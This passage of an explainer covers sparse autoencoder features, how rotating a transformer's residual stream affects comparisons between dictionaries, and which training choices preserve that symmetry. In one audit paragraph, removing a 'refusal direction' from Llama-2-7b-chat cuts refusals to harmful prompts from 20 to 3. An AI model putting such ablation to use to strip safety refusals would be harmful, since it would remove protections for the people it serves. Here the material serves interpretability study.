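# Rotated activations, random seeds and the repeatability of sparse autoencoder features

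## What a sparse autoencoder learns and how two dictionaries are compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. The larger network turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of a word) into a long vector of numbers that are hard to interpret one by one. The SAE learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set that it also learns. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script, percent signs or adverbs of frequency. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how to explain what a network computes in terms of its parts.

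Interpreting a network through its SAE features makes sense only if the features come from the network. If training a second SAE on the same network produces different features, some of the features depend more on the training run than on the network. Checking this requires a way to measure how similar two sets of features are. The measured similarity can be low either because the features differ or because the sets come from two networks that represent the same features in different coordinates.

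### Activations, neurons and directions

At a given layer and token, a network holds a vector of d numbers, called its activation. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, carry one such vector per token from the first layer to the last. This vector is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding, its initial vector, and every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its output back. It has 512 coordinates in the small model Pythia-70m and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

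Interpreting an activation one coordinate, or neuron, at a time works badly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suggest the cause is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular mix of many neurons. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains why this can work. Projecting an activation onto one feature's direction returns that feature's value plus interference. Each other active feature adds to the interference its own value times the cosine between the two directions, so the interference stays small if few features are active at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular.

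There is even less reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful. Layers interact with the stream only through linear maps, so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating it together with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. In theory, then, a single coordinate is no more special than any other direction. But Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* finds that some coordinates do stand out in trained models. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which normalizes its updates separately for each coordinate, and it rules out layer normalization and rounding error as causes.

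### The autoencoder and its loss

For an activation h, an SAE with F features computes

z = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + b′

Row i of the encoder matrix W is the direction that detects feature i. The code zᵢ, which is zero or positive, measures how strongly the feature is active. Column i of the decoder matrix D is the direction the feature adds back, and b and b′ are biases. The decoder columns together form the dictionary. Its size F usually exceeds d several times over, since the point is to find more features than there are coordinates. Training minimizes

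L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α·R(z)

where R penalizes activity in the codes and α sets how much that counts. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compare several choices of the nonlinearity σ and the penalty R, and three of them recur throughout the literature:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and adds the sum of the codes to the loss, so that all activity has a price.
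- TopK keeps the k largest codes for each token and sets the rest to zero, which makes a penalty unnecessary.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, passes values above it unchanged and sets everything below it to zero.

Most recipes also hold every decoder column at length one. Otherwise, under an L1 penalty, doubling a column and halving its code would lower the loss without changing the reconstruction. The order of the features is still arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that shuffling the encoder rows and the decoder columns together gives an SAE that computes the same function with the same features. Feature 300 of one dictionary therefore has no particular relation to feature 300 of another, so any comparison has to begin by pairing features up.

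### Rotation, invariance and equivariance

A rotation here means multiplication by an orthogonal matrix Q, one for which QᵀQ is the identity, so reflections count as rotations too. Rotations preserve all lengths and angles. A signed permutation is a rotation that only reorders the coordinates and flips some of their signs. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) gives an example in which coordinate 17 in one model equals minus coordinate 203 in another, while both models compute the same function.

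A function f is invariant under a transformation g if f(gx) = f(x), and equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x). The length of a vector is invariant under rotation. The mean of a cloud of points is equivariant, because rotating the cloud rotates its mean in the same way. Rotating an SAE's activations, encoder directions, decoder directions and decoder bias by the same Q leaves the codes and the loss unchanged. The loss is therefore invariant under this joint rotation, and the set of best dictionaries is equivariant under rotation of the activations.

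Rotating the codes, unlike rotating the activations, changes the loss. Zhao explains that a dense code has many equally good rotated versions, so its coordinates need not correspond to anything stable, and that sparsity removes most of this freedom. If two features have codes (1, 0), rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives each a code of about 0.71 in size. A matching change to the decoder preserves the reconstruction, but two features are now active instead of one, and the L1 penalty has grown from 1 to about 1.41. Rotating the activations leaves the codes unchanged, so the penalty stays the same.

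Rotating the coordinates of an activation changes only the numbers that describe it, while rotating the input image produces a new activation in the same network. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) studies rotated inputs, using networks that process images of shapes, galaxies and cells, where a picture turned by 90 degrees still shows the same object. Its SAE learns codes that stay the same under such turns, along with a separate matrix that predicts how the activation changes.

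### Pairing features and scoring the pairs

Comparisons usually start with the cosine similarity of two decoder directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Researchers use the F × F table of cosines to pair features in one of two ways. Best match pairs each feature of dictionary A with its nearest neighbor in dictionary B, even if several features share that neighbor. One-to-one matching uses every feature once and applies the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the largest total cosine. If A splits a concept into three near-copies and B has a single feature for it, best match can produce three successful matches, while one-to-one matching can produce at most one.

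For two SAEs of equal size, the choice between best match and one-to-one assignment rarely matters. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both and got nearly the same set of matched features, with an overlap (features in both sets divided by features in either) of 0.978. Best match takes less compute, and it also works when the dictionaries have different sizes, where one-to-one assignment has to leave some features unmatched.

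A pair then counts as a match if its cosine is above some threshold, most often 0.7. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses that value with best matching. Paulo and Belrose found that matched cosines fall into two clumps, one high and one low, which gives some empirical basis for a cutoff between them. But 0.7 isn't a strict standard, because it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and a direction at that angle captures only about half the squared length of its partner. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the threshold lowers the share of reproducible features but doesn't change the ranking of the SAE types, so rankings deserve more trust than any single percentage.

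The percentage of features counted as shared can depend far more on the exact rule for counting them than on the matching algorithm, so it means little unless the rule is stated. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared only if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions give it the same partner, and both cosines are at least 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both this rule and the plain decoder threshold to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one configuration, 48% of features passed the decoder threshold, but under 2% met Paulo and Belrose's rule.

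Some papers skip the threshold and report the mean maximum cosine, which is each feature's highest cosine with any feature in the other dictionary, averaged over all features. This measure is simple but has the same weakness as best matching. It also hides the shape of the distribution. The mean is 0.6 if half the features have a maximum cosine of 1.0 and half have 0.2, and it is also 0.6 if every feature has a maximum cosine of 0.6.

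None of these numbers involves running the SAE. Firing correlation does: one feeds the same text through both models, records how strongly each feature fires on each token, and correlates the two records. Bricken and colleagues introduced it for SAEs as activation similarity, because features from different models need a description that doesn't depend on either model's coordinates. Two features can agree on one kind of measure and disagree on the other. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combines them in a formula for SAEs with unit-length decoder columns. What a feature adds to an activation is its code times its decoder direction. The squared difference between what two matched features add, relative to the size of the first one's contribution, is

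1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine of the two lists of codes, and r is the ratio of their sizes. With identical codes (r = ρ = 1), a pair right at c = 0.7 has an error of 0.6. Li tolerates at most 0.25, which at equal size requires cρ to reach 0.875. As a check, Li also built altered copies of SAEs that keep every decoder direction and shuffle the encoder rows among the features. Every pair then has a decoder cosine of exactly 1, and in no pair did removing the matched feature reproduce the effect of removing the original.

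Explained variance scores a whole SAE on a set of activations:

EV = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation and E is the average over tokens. Perfect reconstruction scores 1 and always guessing the mean scores 0. EV is negative when the reconstruction has a larger error than guessing the mean. For example, if the reconstruction departs from the mean by the right amount but in a perpendicular direction, the error is twice the variance and EV is −1. A high EV is weak evidence about the features. Li trained SAEs on a layer of the vision model DINOv2 while keeping their decoder directions frozen at random initial values. These SAEs still explained about 81% of the variance, compared with about 90% for normally trained ones, though they needed roughly twice as many active features per token.

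Now take one trained model, rotate its coordinates by a random Q, and rotate its SAE to match. The two SAEs contain the same features by construction. The measures respond as follows:

| Measure | Effect of rotating one model's coordinates |
|---|---|
| Decoder or encoder cosine, with either way of matching | Falls to chance level |
| Mean maximum cosine | Falls to chance level |
| Cosines among features of the same dictionary | None |
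| Firing correlation, each SAE on its own model | None |
| Explained variance, each SAE on its own model | None |
| Explained variance, one model's SAE on the other's activations | Falls, often below zero |

A low decoder cosine between two models doesn't show that their features differ until someone has ruled out a change of coordinates. Some measures avoid this problem because they compare whole layers and ignore the choice of axes, but they don't show which individual features correspond. Sweeney points to several such measures that are rotation-invariant by construction.

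### What chance alone produces

The best match among thousands of candidates will have a higher cosine than a typical pair even by chance, so the threshold should be compared with the cosines expected between random directions. In three dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, as *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (2011) notes. In higher dimensions, the cosines cluster more tightly around 0. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1/d, which *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives for comparing text embeddings. For d = 512, the standard deviation is 0.044.

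The chance that one random cosine exceeds t is roughly exp(−dt²/2). Among F random directions, the expected number above t is F times that, and it drops to one at

t ≈ √(2 ln F / d)

This is the approximate chance level for the best match. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) establishes limit laws for a closely related quantity, the smallest angle between any two directions in a random set. For d = 512 and F = 4,096, the formula gives 0.18, slightly above the typical best cosine of about 0.16. For d = 64 and F = 512, it gives 0.44, also slightly above the typical value of about 0.37.

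*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares dictionaries of exactly these two sizes, from Pythia-70m and from a toy transformer, and counts a match at a cosine of 0.5 in both. At d = 512, random directions almost never reach 0.5. At d = 64, about 0.6% of features would reach it by chance, which is still rare, but the chance level of 0.44 is close to the threshold. The formula also assumes that directions are spread evenly over all d dimensions. If two dictionaries both crowd into the same 32 of the 64 dimensions, the chance level rises to 0.62, and a threshold of 0.5 no longer distinguishes real matches from chance. Taking the absolute value of the cosine, as Jedryszek and Crook do, doubles the number of candidates and raises the chance level at d = 64 from 0.44 to 0.47.

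The 0.7 convention is safer in the settings where researchers usually apply it. For GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions and a dictionary of 16,384 features, the formula gives 0.16.

### Four things that can vary

Two dictionaries can differ because someone changed the coordinates, the SAE seed, the dictionary size or the model.

The simplest case is a change of coordinates alone. The model computes the same outputs from the same inputs, and a known matrix Q maps each old activation to its new version, so there is an exact answer to compare the cosines with.

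The SAE seed sets the random start of the autoencoder's training. Changing it doesn't change the activations, so both dictionaries use the same coordinates, and a low cosine between two features means they point in different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues feed every SAE the same activations in the same order, so the runs differ only in their starting weights. Features are stable if they reappear in nearly all such runs and unstable if they reappear in almost none.

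An SAE with a larger dictionary can divide the same activations more finely. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, in a dictionary of 512 features and three in a dictionary of 4,096. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) train SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. Over that range the chance level also rises, from 0.16 to 0.21 at d = 512, because a larger dictionary offers more candidates.

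Replacing the model is the hardest case to interpret, because the coordinates, the activations and perhaps the features all change together. The new model may differ only in its model seed, which sets the random start of the network's own training, or it may be a different network. Either way, the comparison needs a second SAE, so the SAE seed can also affect the result. Two SAEs of the same shape that start from the same seed begin with identical dictionaries, and features that barely move in training will match even if the networks have nothing in common. Paulo and Belrose suspect a similar effect in earlier work that matched features across layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, because they learned that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed.

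## Rewriting one model in new coordinates without changing its outputs

A rotated copy of a language model is easy to make, and some compression software makes one as its first step. The copy's weights and activations differ from the original's, but its outputs are the same for every input. Such copies make it harder to compare features across two models.

### How the weights absorb a rotation

Each weight matrix that touches the residual stream either reads from it or writes to it. A reading matrix W takes the activation h and computes something for use inside a layer, such as the queries, keys and values of attention. A writing matrix U takes the layer's internal result a and adds Ua + c to the stream, where c is a bias. To rotate the stream by an orthogonal matrix Q, one edits the weights as follows:

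- Replace each token's embedding e with Qe, so that the stream starts out rotated.
- Replace each reading matrix W with WQᵀ. It now receives Qh and returns WQᵀQh = Wh, exactly as before.
- Replace each writing matrix U with QU and each bias c with Qc, so that the layer adds Q(Ua + c).

After a layer writes to the stream, the stream holds Qh + Q(Ua + c) = Q(h + Ua + c), the old activation rotated by Q. The same holds after every later layer. The output head, which turns the last activation into a score (a logit) for each possible next token, is also a reading matrix, so it returns the original scores. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove the result this way in *SliceGPT*, following the computation from the embedding to the head.

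A two-coordinate case can be checked by hand. Let Q send (h₁, h₂) to (−h₂, h₁), and let h = (3, 5). In the original model, a reading row (2, 1) returns 2·3 + 1·5 = 11. In the copy, the activation is (−5, 3) and the row is (−1, 2), which again returns (−1)·(−5) + 2·3 = 11. If a layer adds (1, −2) to h in the original, it adds (2, 1) to the activation in the copy. The original sum is (4, 3) and the copy's sum is (−3, 4), which is (4, 3) rotated by Q.

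The embedding, all the layers and the output head have to share one Q because every layer adds to the same running sum. *ARO* (2026) makes this point about transformers in general. A network can instead use a different rotation for each block, as SliceGPT does, but then each residual connection needs an extra matrix to convert between coordinates.

Some networks' activations can be stretched as well as rotated without changing the outputs. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied the last hidden layer's activations in small image classifiers by invertible matrices that stretch the space, and undid the change in the linear readout. All predictions stayed the same, but in a network trained on handwritten digits the cosine between two activations changed by 0.13 on average. A transformer's residual stream allows less freedom because its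 layers normalize each activation by its length before using it, and stretching some directions more than others changes the activations' relative lengths.

### Which rotations normalization allows

Many current models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, use RMSNorm. It divides h by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate j by a learned number γⱼ, the gain. The division causes no trouble, since a rotation preserves length. The gains do, because the copy needs new gains γ′ for which rotating and then scaling gives the same result as scaling and then rotating:

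diag(γ′) Q = Q diag(γ)

Here diag(γ) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. Comparing the entries in row i and column j gives γ′ᵢQᵢⱼ = Qᵢⱼγⱼ, so γ′ᵢ = γⱼ wherever Qᵢⱼ isn't zero. If row i has nonzero entries in two columns j and k, then γⱼ = γₖ. So when all the gains differ, each row of Q has exactly one nonzero entry. That entry is 1 or −1 because the rows have length one, so Q is a signed permutation. The new gains are the old ones reordered, with their signs unchanged.

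If the original has gains of 2 and 1 and the copy's coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, no fixed pair of gains in the copy can reproduce the original's scaling. The original scales (1, 0) to (2, 0), so the copy has to scale (0.71, 0.71) to (1.41, 1.41), which requires a gain of 2 on both coordinates. But the original leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so the copy also has to leave (−0.71, 0.71) unchanged, which requires a gain of 1 on both.

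A rotation can mix two coordinates without changing the model's outputs only if their gains are equal in every normalization layer. Sweeney looked for such pairs in the stored weights of five public models. In Llama-3.2-1B, a single normalization layer gives the same gain to as many as 345 of the 2,048 coordinates, but no two coordinates have equal gains in all 33 layers. The other four models have no such pair either, so the restriction to signed permutations is exact for all five.

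LayerNorm, the older method, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each coordinate. This singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Reordering the coordinates doesn't change their mean, but flipping a single sign does. For example, subtracting the mean from (4, 1, 1) gives (2, −1, −1). If the copy flips the third coordinate, its result would have to be (2, −1, 1). Subtracting the mean can't produce that vector, because its coordinates add up to 2 and mean-subtracted coordinates always add up to 0. Flipping all the signs together works if the offset that LayerNorm adds at the end also changes sign. This leaves the permutations and one global sign flip.

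| Weights | Coordinate changes that preserve the outputs |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm, gains in place | Signed permutations |
| LayerNorm, gains in place | Permutations, with or without a flip of all signs |
| Either, after folding the gains (and any mean subtraction) into neighboring weights | All rotations |

Sweeney tested the first two rows on seven models, from the 60-million-parameter T5-small to Llama-3.1-8B, by applying random coordinate changes of the permitted kind. No output score changed by more than 0.00013, which is the size of error expected from rounding. As a control, Sweeney flipped the signs of coordinates independently at random in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, and scores changed by as much as 106.

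The last row of the table depends on folding the normalization gain γ into the matrix that follows it. A reading matrix W that follows RMSNorm computes W diag(γ)n, where n is the normalized activation. Multiplying each column j of W by γⱼ in advance and setting the gain to 1 gives the same result. This folding leaves the residual stream unchanged and makes all gains equal, so the argument above no longer rules anything out. LayerNorm also requires moving its mean subtraction into the embedding and the writing matrices, which removes a component of the residual stream that had no effect on any layer.

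So the restriction to signed permutations comes from how the weights are stored, and rewriting the weights removes it. SliceGPT rotates the activations so that most of their variance falls on the first coordinates, then deletes the last ones. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates Llama 2 models so that they can run with four bits per number. In both methods the rotation itself leaves the model's outputs unchanged, and any loss of quality comes from the deletion or rounding that follows. Two downloaded versions of one model may therefore have activations that differ by a dense rotation, in which each new coordinate mixes all the old ones.

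### Auditing claims about single coordinates

Suppose a researcher finds that setting coordinate 17 of the residual stream to zero changes the model's answers. If a signed permutation moves that coordinate to position 203 and flips its sign, the same experiment on the relabeled copy has to zero coordinate 203. Zeroing coordinate 17 in the copy would test something unrelated. The sign flip doesn't affect zeroing, but an experiment that adds 5 to the original coordinate has to add −5 in the copy.

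Sweeney uses this to audit analysis methods. The audit applies a known relabeling, confirms that the outputs haven't changed, repeats the analysis on the copy, and compares the two lists of coordinates before and after mapping the numbers back. One of the audited methods, gradient-times-activation attribution, estimates each coordinate's contribution by multiplying its value by the derivative of the output with respect to it. In four language models, the ten highest-scoring coordinates of the original and of the copy had no coordinate numbers in common before mapping back, and all ten agreed afterward. Flipping a coordinate's sign also flips the sign of its derivative, so the product stays the same and only the reordering has to be undone.

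The refusal audit concerns a direction instead of a coordinate. Earlier work found that subtracting a chat model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean on harmful ones gives a direction that controls whether the model refuses. Sweeney repeated this on Llama-2-7b-chat, where removing the direction cut refusals on 20 harmful prompts from 20 to 3. The relabeled copy's output scores matched the original's to within 0.00004. The direction's ten largest coordinates again had entirely different index numbers, and reversing the relabeling recovered all ten.

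The audit tested steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change the model's behavior, on TinyLlama for positive sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. The correctly relabeled vectors had the same effect as the originals to within 0.00003. Of their ten largest coordinates, an average of 0.05 matched the originals' for sentiment and none did for the other two behaviors. Two random sets of ten from TinyLlama's 2,048 coordinates would share about 0.05 on average, so the raw coordinates in one copy don't help predict those in the other.

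The algebra fixes all of these outcomes in advance if the code is correct, so they serve as a check on the code. They also show how completely a list of coordinates can change while the model stays the same. They don't refute the original findings, because removing the refusal direction still stops the refusals, and a coordinate whose ablation changes the answers in one copy has a counterpart that does the same in the other. But it would be a mistake to publish the number 17 as if it applied to another set of weights.

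Correcting the order of the coordinates but not their signs can be worse than correcting neither. Sweeney trained an adapter, a small set of weight changes, that raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews from about 52% to 94.5%, then moved it to a relabeled copy of the model. The adapter scored 94.4% there with both order and signs corrected, 62.2% with neither corrected, and 52.3% with only the order corrected, which is no better than having no adapter.

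If nobody has recorded the relabeling, it can be recovered by running the same text through both copies and pairing the coordinates whose values have the largest absolute correlation. The absolute value is necessary because a coordinate whose sign has flipped has a strongly negative correlation with its true partner, so a method that looks for the largest positive correlation will miss this match. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using positive correlations recovered just under half of the coordinate order, as theory predicts when half the signs are negative, while using absolute values recovered all of it. For TinyLlama, 22 tokens of text were enough. The method works so well because the two copies compute the same function, and matching checkpoints that were trained separately is much harder.

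With a dense rotation the very idea of a single coordinate is lost. Zeroing coordinate 17 in the original corresponds, in the copy, to

h′ → h′ − q(qᵀh′)

where h′ is the copy's activation and q is column 17 of Q. This subtracts the part of the activation that lies along q, and it generally changes every coordinate. Sweeney proves that signed permutations are the only rotations that turn every ablation of coordinates into another ablation of coordinates. A claim about coordinate 17 does survive a dense rotation, but only when restated as a claim about a direction. SAE features are directions to begin with, so claims about them need no such restating.

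### Hidden MLP units have a separate symmetry

Researchers also use the word neuron for the hidden units of the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. These units sit between a reading matrix and a writing matrix, and the reading matrix cancels any rotation of the residual stream before the hidden units compute anything. Each hidden unit therefore has the same value on every token as it did before the rotation.

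Reordering an MLP's hidden units leaves its function unchanged if the rows of the reading matrix and the columns of the writing matrix are reordered together. General rotations do change the function, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, and mixing two units before it isn't the same as mixing them afterwards. In a plain MLP even a sign flip fails, since ReLU turns 3 into 3 but −3 into 0. Llama-style MLPs are gated, so they multiply each unit's nonlinear output by a second, purely linear one. Sweeney shows that one can flip the sign of that linear factor and undo the flip in the writing matrix.

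A hidden unit is therefore a better candidate for a real part of the model than a residual coordinate. It can get a new number, and in gated MLPs a new sign or scale, but no change of coordinates turns it into a mixture of other units. Its number is still arbitrary. For example, work on "knowledge neurons" in the language model BERT traced the association between Ireland and Dublin to unit 2141 in one layer and unit 1122 in the next. When Sweeney permuted BERT's hidden units, the outputs of its MLP layers stayed the same to within 0.00004, but the reported numbers no longer referred to the same units.

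### Coordinates that training makes special

In trained models, the directions in the residual stream are not all alike. Anthropic examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, and found that 20 to 60 of the coordinates in a typical layer reached values far outside the normal range. If all directions were alike, a large feature would point in a random direction and spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each.

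The researchers measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and larger when extreme values are more common. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a bell curve, so a model without special coordinates should score 3. The trained model scored far higher, but its score fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers multiplied its activations by a random rotation. QuaRot's rotation likewise removes the outliers in the tenth layer of Llama-2-7B without changing the model's outputs. The outliers therefore depend on how the activations line up with the coordinate axes, and the model doesn't need that alignment to produce its outputs.

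A model doesn't need the alignment to learn, either. Anthropic trained one model with the same fixed random rotation between the residual stream and every layer, and another with a different rotation each time a layer read from or wrote to the stream. Both reached the same loss as an ordinary model, and in both the kurtosis of the residual stream was about 3. The heavy tails reappeared in the first model in the coordinates that its layers shared, but nearly vanished everywhere in the second. The outliers seem to arise only when many layers use the same coordinates, with each layer contributing a little.

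Anthropic suspected Adam's coordinate-by-coordinate scaling but didn't train a model without Adam. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which has no preferred coordinates. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. But the two optimizers also differ in other ways, and gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) has a cleaner comparison because it keeps Adam and changes only the coordinates in which Adam gathers its statistics. Rotating those coordinates nearly eliminated the outliers. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that Adam is the main cause.

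The exact symmetry holds for any finished weights, however they were produced. A model with many outliers, meaning unusually large values on a few axes, has rotated copies that have no outliers and produce identical outputs. But outliers make the axes the model was trained in a natural choice for describing it, and an analysis that uses those axes may find structure that would be hard to see after a random rotation.

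Further training can also break the equivalence. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, rotated the query and key weights inside attention heads without changing the model's function, and found that the two versions diverged from the first step of training with Adam. A signed permutation does not cause this divergence, because Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate and ignores the sign when it sets the step size. Applying a signed permutation to an RMSNorm model's starting weights and training on the same data in the same order would produce, up to rounding, the original trained model with the same permutation applied. Adam can therefore explain why large features line up with coordinate axes, but not why one of them ends up on a particular coordinate, such as 17. That depends on the random starting weights, so two models trained from different model seeds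 can both have outlier coordinates, but at different positions.

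## Training an autoencoder on rotated activations

Rotating a model's activations and rotating the SAE to match leaves the training objective exactly unchanged, for any rotation. It is therefore natural to expect an SAE trained on rotated activations to learn a rotated copy of the original dictionary. Whether it does depends on the starting weights, the optimizer and how the activations are scaled beforehand.

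### The loss under a joint rotation

Take an SAE with encoder matrix W, encoder bias b, decoder matrix D and decoder bias b′, and let Q be any orthogonal matrix. Replace every activation h with Qh, and change the SAE to match:

- The encoder matrix becomes WQᵀ, which turns every encoder direction by Q.
- The encoder bias b stays as it is.
- The decoder matrix becomes QD and the decoder bias becomes Qb′.

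On the rotated activation, the new SAE computes the codes

σ(WQᵀQh + b) = σ(Wh + b) = z

which are the old ones. Its reconstruction is

QDz + Qb′ = Q(Dz + b′) = Qĥ

and its squared error is

‖Qh − Qĥ‖² = ‖Q(h − ĥ)‖² = ‖h − ĥ‖²

because a rotation preserves length. The penalty R(z) depends only on the codes, so it doesn't change either. The loss is therefore the same on every activation, and so on every batch. Many SAEs also subtract the decoder bias from the activation before encoding it, and the same cancellation covers them, since WQᵀ(Qh − Qb′) = W(h − b′).

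Sweeney proves this result for an SAE with an L1 penalty and states it for permutations and signed permutations, the coordinate changes that a transformer permits with its normalization gains in place. But the proof uses only the fact that QᵀQ is the identity, so it also covers dense rotations, including those that compression software applies to a model.

Rotating by Qᵀ undoes the rotation by Q, so each SAE for the original activations corresponds to exactly one SAE for the rotated activations, with the same loss. The two problems therefore have the same lowest achievable loss, and rotating any minimum of one, including local minima where training may get stuck, gives a minimum of the other.

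### An example in two dimensions

Consider two features with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the same directions in the encoder, no biases, and TopK with k = 1. The activation (1.8, 2.4) has dot products of 1.8 and 3 with the two directions. TopK keeps the 3, and the reconstruction 3·(0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) is exact. A turn by 90 degrees sends (x, y) to (−y, x) and gives the following:

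| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of feature 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Direction of feature 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Activation | (1.8, 2.4) | (−2.4, 1.8) |
| Dot product with feature 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Dot product with feature 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Reconstruction | (1.8, 2.4) | (−2.4, 1.8) |

Suppose a researcher who doesn't know about the rotation matches the two dictionaries by decoder cosine. Rotated feature 1 has a cosine of 0 with its true partner and 0.8 with original feature 2, so it passes the 0.7 threshold with the wrong partner. Rotated feature 2 has a cosine of −0.8 with original feature 1 and 0 with its true partner, so it has no match. The researcher would report that half of the features are shared, based on one false match. With absolute cosines, both features would match the wrong partners. Multiplying the rotated directions by Qᵀ before matching gives both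 true pairs a cosine of 1.

The codes show that the match is false, since rotated feature 1 is inactive on this activation while original feature 2 has a code of 3. False matches with a cosine of 0.8 also result from the low dimension. With hundreds of coordinates, a random rotation would leave the best cosines near the chance level, and the researcher would find almost no matches.

### Design choices that keep or break the symmetry

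The proof extends to any part of the training recipe that depends only on the codes, or only on lengths and angles in the activation space. L1 penalties, TopK and JumpReLU act only on the codes. Constraints on the decoder usually involve lengths, which a rotation preserves. Some recipes fix the decoder columns at unit length, while *Aligned Training* (2026) instead multiplies each code's penalty by the length of its column. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) also removes the part of each column's gradient that points along the column, which requires only dot products and so keeps the symmetry. An L2 penalty on the weights keeps it too, because the sum of the squared weights is the sum of the squared lengths of the encoder and decoder directions.

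Preprocessing is compatible with rotation if preprocessing and then rotating the activations gives the same result as rotating and then preprocessing them. Subtracting the mean meets this condition, and so does dividing all activations by one number, such as their average length. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) remove the direction of largest variance, which can hold up to 99.9% of the total, before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This treats one direction differently from the rest, but it is still compatible with rotation because that direction rotates with the data.

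If each coordinate is standardized by its own standard deviation, rotating the activations beforehand changes the SAE's training problem. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1. Dividing each by its own standard deviation turns the elongated cloud of activations into a round one. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates have a standard deviation of about 7.1, and their correlation is 0.98. Standardizing then shrinks the cloud but leaves it elongated, and no rotation can turn the round cloud into this one. The effect should be large in a residual stream, because a dense rotation removes the outlying coordinates that standardization would otherwise shrink.

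*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) normalizes its activations by their training mean and standard deviation before training an SAE. This preserves the rotational symmetry only if all coordinates share a single standard deviation rather than each having its own, so readers need to check which kind a recipe uses.

An L1 penalty on the weights, rather than the codes, also favors the coordinate axes. The direction (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has an L1 norm of 1.41. The penalty therefore pushes the dictionary toward directions with few nonzero coordinates, and the rotation determines which directions those are.

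| Choice | Signed permutations | All rotations |
|---|---|---|
| L1 on codes, TopK, JumpReLU | Keeps | Keeps |
| Unit-length decoder columns | Keeps | Keeps |
| L1 on codes weighted by column length | Keeps | Keeps |
| L2 penalty on weights | Keeps | Keeps |
| Subtracting the mean, dividing by one number | Keeps | Keeps |
| Standardizing each coordinate separately | Keeps | Breaks |
| L1 penalty on weights | Keeps | Breaks |

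Whitening multiplies the centered activations by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix, so that every direction has a variance of one. This stretches the space, so it is not a rotation. An SAE trained on whitened activations minimizes ‖Σ^(−1/2)(h − ĥ)‖², which gives errors along low-variance directions much more weight than before. Its dictionary is therefore not the original one in new coordinates. Stretching also changes angles. In the example above, doubling the second coordinate lowers the cosine between the two features from 0.6 to 0.35. Cain describes whitening as a choice of how to measure lengths and angles. Delisle and Tan cite work by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening made SAE features better at detecting concepts but made reconstruction worse.

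Whitening both the original and the rotated activations is harmless, however. The covariance of the rotated activations is QΣQᵀ, and

(QΣQᵀ)^(−1/2) Qh = QΣ^(−1/2)h

so the two whitened sets still differ by exactly Q. Whitening breaks the comparison only when one SAE uses it and the other doesn't. The same goes for any other non-orthogonal map that someone applies to just one of the two sets.

### Rotating the codes instead

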